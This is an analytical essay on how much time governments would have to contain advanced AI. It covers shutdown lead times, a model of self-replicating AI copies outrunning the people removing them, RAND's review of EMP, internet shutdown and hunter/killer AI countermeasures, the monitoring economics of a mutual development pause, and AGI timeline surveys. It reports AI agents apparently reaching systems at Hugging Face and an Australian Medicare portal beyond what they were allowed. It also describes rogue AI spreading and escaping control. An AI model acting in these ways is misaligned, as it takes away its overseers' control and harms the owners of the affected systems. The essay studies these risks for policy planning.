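Nobody can order a shutdown at the source of an attack without knowing what the source is. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026. It detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, and it could protect its own systems without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, nine days after it began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

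A second incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI reported it to the government 84 days later, on 10 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of the delay in Australian time, which puts the access on 19 June.

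| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 days |
| From the email to the agency noticing it | About 36 hours |
| From noticing it to taking the portal offline | About 4 days |

Most of the delay came before the government knew about the incident. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Officials rated the incident low-impact, so the four days they took to act are a poor guide to how fast they would move in an emergency. The 54 days are more worrying, because a government can't treat something as an emergency until somebody notices it.

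Even after officials notice an attack, they may not know what to do until they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide.

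The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI had spread as far as the scenario described. The exercise suggests that a forecaster should include the time needed for attribution in the lead time. It isn't evidence about how long attribution takes or how fast an AI could spread, because the designers chose both the week's delay and the extent of the spread.

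Participants wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis and the ability to analyse AI systems quickly. Smith and colleagues also note that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. A plan could save time by starting with steps that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as isolating infected machines.

### A race between spread and response

A simple model shows why these delays matter. Suppose that one copy escapes, that the number of copies doubles every d hours, and that the response begins after R hours. By then, the copies have doubled R/d times:

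copies = 2^(R/d)

The table applies this to delays like those above. The doubling times are invented.

| Response begins after | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every day | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 hours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 days | More than the hardware allows | 512 | 2 |
| 84 days | More than the hardware allows | More than the hardware allows | 4,096 |

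Available hardware limits the number of copies. Epoch AI has counted roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, enough to run about 1.3 million copies if each needs 16. Copies that doubled every six hours would reach that number in five days, so growth would have to slow well before then as suitable machines ran out.

The size of the weights also limits how fast the number of copies can double. Sending 1.4 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3, takes around 3 hours at one gigabit per second and 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. Data centers can have much faster connections, but limiting the traffic that leaves them would lengthen the doubling time.

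This is only a model, and nobody has shown that an AI system can keep spreading like this in the real world. AISI's controlled tests show that AI systems can carry out much of a break-in on an undefended simulated network. To keep spreading, a system would also have to find suitable chips, move its weights to them unnoticed, and stay there once the owners started looking.

The response has to do more than begin in time, because the copies keep doubling while the authorities remove them. If there are N copies, new ones appear at a rate of about N × ln(2) / d per hour. If the authorities can remove c copies an hour, they gain ground only while N is below c × d / ln(2). The time after an escape before one copy grows to that number is:

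T = d × log₂(c × d / ln(2))

Suppose that c is 5 and that copies double every 24 hours. The authorities then lose the race if they start when there are more than 173 copies, which happens after 7.4 days. If copies double every 12 hours, the limit is 87 copies, and they have only 3.2 days.

This gives an estimate of when the containment window closes. Suppose the authorities need three days to begin removing copies, and that the doubling time starts at 24 hours and halves every year as models improve. T would fall to three days after about 13 months, and the window would close. If the authorities could begin within one day, it would stay open for about 28 months. Preparation that saved two days in an emergency would therefore keep the window open about 15 months longer.

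Every number in that example is a guess, and c is especially hard to estimate because the authorities can remove only the copies they find. The calculation is mainly useful for showing what to measure. A drill could measure the response time and the removal rate, while controlled tests could give early evidence about the doubling time.

### When nobody knows where the copies are

How long a search would take depends largely on how much hardware each copy of the AI needs. Based on the data-center counts cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors checking 200 sites a day could cover every site large enough for 10,000 H100s within a week. Covering every site large enough for 100 H100s would take 50 to 150 days, and a copy could move during that time.

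A government might then consider acting against every possible host at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also published by RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to do this: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. He chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone, quickly and worldwide. He assumes that the AI threatens catastrophe and has spread around the world or is about to.

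The United States would create the pulse by detonating nuclear warheads high above the ground. At full strength, the electric field would reach 50,000 volts per meter, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna and could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be well shielded too. Each detonation would produce more than three-quarters of the maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 detonations.

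The pulse would also do enormous harm to people. It could wreck power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much equipment a pulse would disable without setting one off. He concludes a pulse may not be a viable option, since an AI with shielded hardware or backups might recover while people had lost the systems they needed to fight it.

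An internet shutdown could work in three ways:

- **Routing.** The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing the routes that data follows. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer considers this the more tractable target. Other servers keep copies of the records, though, so most lookups might keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
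- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

All three would cripple services that people depend on, and none would remove copies that were already running. People would have to hunt for those copies without the internet.

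Slowing the spread could still help. Suppose an AI starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every day. If the authorities disrupted the network after three days, so that the number then doubled only every four days, there would be about 23 copies by day nine instead of 512. Whether that would justify the harm from the disruption depends on whether anyone could find and remove those 23.

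The specialised AI tools come in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative. Hunter/killer AI would have to stay under human control, and the restrictions needed for that might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. But it could openly use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

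Vermeer leaves out cutting the power to particular data centers, isolating parts of a network, nontechnical approaches such as deterrence, and strikes on power or computing infrastructure, which he thinks would be hard to carry out worldwide. He expects options such as local power cuts to work better than an electromagnetic pulse where the authorities can identify specific targets, and he thinks plans agreed with other countries beforehand could make more options available. His findings are good evidence that the United States, acting alone and unprepared, could not reliably stop copies that had spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence against shutdowns at known sites or a search that many governments had planned together.

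### When vital services depend on the model

Officials may be technically able to shut down a model but still hesitate because people need it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the technology and security industries after the June withdrawal. The White House had banned only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The error message Willison received told users to switch to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, so customers still had a substitute. Ordering a shutdown of every model that a hospital or bank could use would be much harder.

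Dependence can also delay a shutdown. Suppose hospitals and banks need two days' notice to switch to manual procedures. If copies of the AI double every day, officials who wait will face four times as many. They could act immediately, but patients and customers would then suffer some of the harm. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, which would make it easier to act at once.

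The people responding to the emergency may also depend on AI. As with a recall, the developer could keep the model available to trusted defenders, but in an emergency it would first have to be sure the copies they used were safe to run.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes advanced AI and increasingly autonomous agents becoming part of complex economic, technical and social systems. A forecaster can't tell from that trend alone when a shutdown would become unacceptable. A better closing event would be the date when hospitals, payment systems or power companies in a named country can no longer operate for 72 hours without outside AI services. Regulators could check this by having these organizations disconnect the services in a planned drill. If a hospital could manage for only ten hours, officials would know that it needed a backup for longer shutdowns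 and could start building one in advance.

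## How much time a mutual pause leaves to answer a secret advance

If rival countries agreed to stop developing more capable AI, they might never need an emergency shutdown, but each would worry that the other was continuing in secret. A country's response window is the time it has to detect and answer a secret advance before it is too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long this window might be and finds that it shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey the rules.

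### Plan A

Gan applies his model to Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They pause in 2035, once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

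*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, describes checks much like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The two countries would track chips and audit each other's data centers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

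Both countries would keep adding computing power throughout, and Gan's argument turns on that growth.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

Gan takes his starting numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

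Gan's model shows how both estimates can be true. A follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader, closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, G, each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at this speed, and diffusion slows because less remains to copy. After t months, a gap that started at G₀ has become:

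G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

At the moment the leader stops, diffusion is contributing u times as much as the follower's own research.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower covers that distance in six months while keeping pace with the leader. Its speed is then 16.7 units a month. For the catch-up to take 12 months, diffusion must supply 13.3 of those 16.7 units a month and the follower's own research 3.4, so u is about 3.9. Six months after the leader stops, 31 units remain and the follower's speed has dropped to 7.5 units a month. The follower needs another six months to cover the remaining 31 units.

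A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months. The 12 months is therefore Gan's assumption, and the model calculates how much diffusion it requires. With a six-month lead, about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from the leader. The share is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

Nobody has measured this share. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, also thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. He now wants the United States to regulate its companies first and then invite China to match it. Gan's number comes from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so Kokotajlo's view isn't independent support for it.

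### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays fixed

During a mutual pause, neither country's best model improves, so the visible gap between them doesn't change, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, but the extra computing power doesn't speed up diffusion.

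In the formula, doubling a halves u. The table compares the resulting catch-up times with those from Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up.

| Secret advance begins | Speed of own research | u | Catch-up time from the formula | Catch-up time in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1× | 3.9 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Month 12 | 2× | 2.0 | 8.2 months | 8.6 months |
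| Month 24 | 4× | 1.0 | 5.1 months | 5.7 months |

The leader must detect the advance and restart its own programme within the catch-up time. Inspectors who could find any violation within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the advance began at month 12, they might not find it until more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader. By month 24, a delay like the 84 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about its agent would use up almost half the catch-up time.

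### How much monitoring both countries would accept

Detecting an advance in time is useful only if the two countries would agree to pay for the monitoring. Gan treats this as a game in which each country can pause or advance, and gives each outcome a value:

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
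| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These values come from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing lowers a country's value by 0.2, and developing AI lowers it by 0.8. A mutual pause, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

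Without monitoring, advancing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 1.0. Both would prefer the mutual pause.

Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). After a finding, the rival restarts and the cheating country gets only the value of a race. Restarting is a believable threat here because a race is worth 1.0 to the rival and waiting only 0.6. Cheating doesn't pay if:

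e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w, or 0.383 / w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

The other limit is how much monitoring the countries will accept. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher in a mutual pause than in a race, but Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27m. They will agree only if m is at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

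Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window, and the follower's catch-up time shrinks to that length at month 18.9. At month 18, each country's payoff from the pause is still 1.04 after deducting for the required monitoring. At month 24 it would be only 0.70, so both countries would rather race.

Deterring a country from cheating takes much less monitoring than catching it reliably. At the start of the pause, monitoring that produces 0.0319 findings a month is enough to deter cheating, but it would catch only 32 percent of secret advances in time. A government might not accept a 68 percent chance that a breakout succeeds. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most the countries would pay for. That maximum would catch 49 percent of secret advances in time, so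 even on its first day the agreement would not satisfy a government that wants high assurance.

Even affordable monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to cheat, racing is still the best choice for both.

### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the last date at which the agreement can hold under different assumptions:

| Change from the main example | Last date (month) |
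|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8. The pause is due to end at month 36, so a follower that began cheating at month 31.8 or later couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

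Halving the cost of monitoring more than offsets a two-month delay in restarting. With both changes, the agreement can hold until month 25.4.

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. Gan's simulation suggests it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. At the assumed 10 percent risk, this reduction raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and more monitoring worthwhile. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The gain would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

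Nobody knows what monitoring would cost or how many violations it would find. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, expect the technical methods to need substantial research before anyone could rely on them. Astral Codex Ten gives a more optimistic estimate, that the technology could be ready in one or two years. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Gan's results support preparing them before a pause, because the agreement would not start if monitoring cost twice what he assumed.

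### When the rivals are nearly equal

The main example has a clear leader and a follower that depends on it. If the follower were still six months behind but matched the leader's computing power and did all its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could not start at the assumed monitoring cost. The agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months.

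If two countries have equally capable AI, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating if any lead is decisive. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never holds. If it takes a nine-month lead, the agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it takes a twelve-month lead, until month 12.4.

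Plan A would make the rivals more alike by raising the permitted level of AI capability at the same rate in both countries and making research public. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, China's computing power would rise from about a tenth of America's before the deal to more than half by 2040. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan's rule has it, China could then do its own research at about 76 percent of the American speed. Gan finds that an agreement already fails when a follower six months behind does research at 71 percent of the leader's speed.

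Even the ratio before the deal does not match the main example. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have 32 percent of its research speed, but Gan's follower has only 13 percent. His results for followers on either side of 32 percent put the last date somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8.

Slower growth in computing power would leave more time to respond. In Plan A, computing power grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034, compared with 4 in Gan's example. At Plan A's rates, it would take roughly three to nine years to grow as much as it does in the first 18.9 months of Gan's example. Plan A's five-year pause could last until 2040 at the slower rates if the rivals stayed as unequal as in Gan's main example, but the plan's other provisions make it unlikely that they would.

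### How far to trust the dates

Gan says his dates are boundaries under stated assumptions, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He chose the values in the game without evidence, and the dates depend heavily on them. His own simulation gives very different risks from those in the game, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. At these risks, the leader would rather wait than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable at first. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the agreement fails within days because the countries gain too little from it.

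If the leader expected a race to give it 55 percent of strategic control instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would hold only until month 10.8.

Gan derives the follower's window from an assumed path of research and diffusion, but sets the leader's window at 12 months. More computing power would help the leader cheat too. If the leader's window also shrank, and 12 months of progress gave it a decisive advantage, the last date would be month 12.4.

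The model also treats passing the leader's paused AI as a strategic victory. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something decisive before then.

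This partly explains why Gan's windows are so much shorter than the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than ten years. That estimate is for a hidden project to gain a decisive advantage using 1.5 percent of existing chips. Gan's follower only has to close a six-month gap, and it can use its whole research programme to do so. Gan's pause also begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering but doesn't yet match top experts, which is earlier than Plan A's pause.

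Two further simplifications probably make cooperation look easier than it would be. Every finding in the model is public and true, while real inspectors would face ambiguous evidence and false alarms. The model also includes only the resources used for monitoring, although inspections could expose military secrets. But Gan also leaves out repeated negotiations, which could make cooperation easier because each country would have future agreements to lose.

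The window still shrinks, whatever values the countries place on the outcomes, because computing power grows while capability stands still. In every variation Gan tries where the window starts above zero, it is shorter at month 24 than at the start. He also gets almost the same last date, month 19.1, if full-speed progress from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human experts takes 36 months instead of 18. The advantages of cheaper monitoring and a faster restart also hold generally. A forecaster can rely on the direction of these effects, but should recalculate the date for each agreement.

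### What to do about the growing stock of chips

Forethought raised a similar concern about Plan A four months before Gan's paper. It calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast, compared with about three times under Gan's square-root rule. Using the fivefold estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

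Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research, and an international consortium would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. Gan's model doesn't include this possibility, so the real window might shrink faster than the one in his model.

The AI Futures Project recognizes the problem and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". America would put its data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country's data centers were within the other's reach. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centers.

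Forethought doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the computers within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centers, the United States would destroy China's in return. Both countries would still have computers stored outside the scheme, but China's stock would be a tenth the size of America's. China's threat to destroy American data centers would then fail Gan's test for a restart, that carrying it out must be better than waiting, unless China's leaders feared uncontrolled AI more than losing the race. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, which would let AI decide whether to bomb another country's property.

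Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty, in which rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole dominance through AI before it succeeded. A country that could sabotage such an attempt quickly would not have to win a renewed race, but it would still have to notice the attempt in time.

A simpler remedy is to stop adding chips. Forethought leans towards banning new data centers and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add hardware later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy hardware that people already depended on. Forethought concedes that better software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and that AI that improves through more computing power may be easier to control. In Gan's model, freezing computing power would stop the window from shrinking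 as long as capability also stood still.

### Agreements that plan their own exit

A fixed end date can also protect the countries that comply. If the leader is due to restart before a follower could catch up, the follower can't overtake it during the pause. Gan's 36-month pause lacks this protection between months 18.9 and 31.8. A pause of about 26 months would have no such unprotected period, since the time remaining at month 18.9 would equal the catch-up time. A follower that cheated late in the pause could still have nearly caught up by the time the race resumed.

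Ending the pause sooner also leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent after a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent after a 36-month pause. Those figures assume that the danger ends once the first country reaches the most advanced stage. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it also reaches that stage, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

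Astral Codex Ten similarly uses past treaties to show that agreements may not last. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia and the United States suspended cooperation in 2023 and the limits expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A is therefore meant to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, and the countries would raise the permitted level of AI together before the pause.

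Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets out specific conditions for ending it completely. They mainly say how a dissatisfied member can leave. For an AI agreement, he separates the conditions for relaxing the limits from the conditions for ending the agreement, and expects the limits to be relaxed gradually in a series of steps.

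A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but companies that expected the restrictions to lapse could spend the time preparing to race. A council of experts could judge more directly whether AI had become safe to develop, though governments might reject its conclusions. Finke recommends combining a fixed period with a new organisation, set up at the start, to write the conditions for what follows. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, less than most international agreements require. An open withdrawal would be less dangerous than a secret advance, because the other side could prepare to restart at the same time.

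Negotiators could also account for the shrinking window by including a detection standard that tightens over time, as Gan suggests. With his numbers, the countries would have to show that they could detect an advance and restart within 12 months at first, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If they failed to meet the standard in a drill, the agreement could require them to stop adding chips or to restart earlier than planned.

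## What expert timeline estimates can and cannot tell you

Gan counts his months from the start of a pause, which in his model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. To convert those months into dates, a government would need to know when AI will reach that point. Surveys and forecasting groups publish timeline estimates, but nearly all of them are for when AI will gain a capability, not when a containment option will close.

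Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish three events that forecasters often confuse: a capability first exists, companies build it into widely used products, and it begins to change the economy or the balance of power. Most forecasting methods estimate only when the first will happen. The window for containing AI can close before the first event or after the last. (Language models drafted most of the paper, and RAND researchers then checked and revised it.)

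### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives the dates that two members of the AI Futures Project published in April. The table adds two dates from Metaculus.

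| Forecasters | Event | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (April 2026) | Automated coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project (April 2026) | Automated coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | General AI, including robotics | None | 2032 |
| AI Impacts (December 2024) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
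| Superforecasters (April–May 2026) | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel (April–May 2026) | AGI | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Someone could believe both the first and last dates in the table, because they are for different milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The panel's definition of AGI is much more demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

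The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gives slightly earlier dates. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. By November, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labor. Neither figure means that the automated coder has arrived, because people may still decide what to build and check the results.

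### From a capability date to a closing date

To turn a capability date into a closing date, a forecaster must first decide which capability is worth containing. An automated coder is a reasonable choice under Barnett's definition, since it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. The forecaster must then estimate when someone beyond the authorities' reach will have the same capability, and subtract the lead time.

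The table below applies this to two options. In it, open-weight models follow after 4 to 7 months, the range AISI found for cyberattacks. The other figures are illustrative: the first automated coder takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a hidden site of 10,000 chips can deliver 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one run, and the compute needed to reproduce a known model falls by a factor of 10 to 20 each year.

| Event | If the automated coder arrives in mid-2028 | If it arrives in mid-2030 |
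|---|---|---|
| An open-weight match ends the value of a recall | November 2028 to February 2029 | November 2030 to February 2031 |
| A hidden site can train a match | May to December 2030 | May to December 2032 |
| Last start for chip tracking that takes three years to set up | May to December 2027 | May to December 2029 |

The last row assumes that governments want to stop copies. If they want to prevent the first automated coder, the tracking must be working before anyone trains it. A three-year project would have had to start by mid-2025 under Kokotajlo's date, or would have to start by mid-2027 under Lifland's.

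Better timeline estimates would help a lot with a recall, because the two-year disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland matters far more than the three-month uncertainty in the lag. They would help less with an emergency shutdown, because that window depends on how fast copies spread and how fast the authorities respond.

The panel's date for AGI is a poor starting point for any of these calculations. Its definition of AGI requires a commercial product, but a company could have the model internally long before selling it. The panel was also forecasting when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could take longer still, so a recall might stop working before then.

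A forecast also depends on what it assumes about government intervention. The AI Futures Project admits that it had not been clear about whether its earlier dates allowed for intervention, and that its members had made different assumptions. Since August, its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption suits a government deciding whether to intervene, because if the forecast already included a slowdown, the government might wait, counting on a delay that only its own action would cause.

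These dates don't show how fast AI would improve afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in 2018–2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Such a speed-up would probably shorten the lags in the table, so a forecaster who expects an automated coder soon can't assume they will stay the same.

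### What "2050" means

The expert panel's median of 2050 doesn't mean a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80 percent. Multiplying the two gives:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent. The panel also gives a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, both assuming arrival before 2100. Multiplying these by the 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100 gives overall chances of 20 and 60 percent. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80 percent, and their overall chance is 40 percent by 2047.

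"Roughly" matters here because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. These three invented forecasters show the problem:

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians of the two middle columns gives 40 percent, twice the true median. To find the true median, an analyst needs each panelist's pair of answers and has to multiply each pair before taking the median.

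A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. But a quarter of the experts gave about 80 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less, so a government that plans around the median is relying on an estimate that many of the experts reject.

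### How much the question changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The first group's median was 2042 and the second's was 2098. These are hard to reconcile, since a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in the definitions and wording explain part of it.

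That 56-year gap is almost three times the change in the first date over eight years of AI progress, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of 103 researchers, 22 percent said AGI exists and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The sample is too small to draw many conclusions from about the whole field, but the results show that an expert forecast for AGI means little without a definition of the term.

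When a question is settled by agreement among panelists, forecasters are predicting what other people will think, and readers can mistake their answers for predictions about AI. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error of this kind in how the institute framed an earlier question, and say the institute revised its report after a critic pointed it out. The wording of the 2050 question at least makes clear that it depends on the panelists' agreement.

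### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts defends its method in its *FAQ*, using the 2023 survey as an example. The invitation to that survey didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. These are good reasons to doubt that worried researchers dominated the sample.

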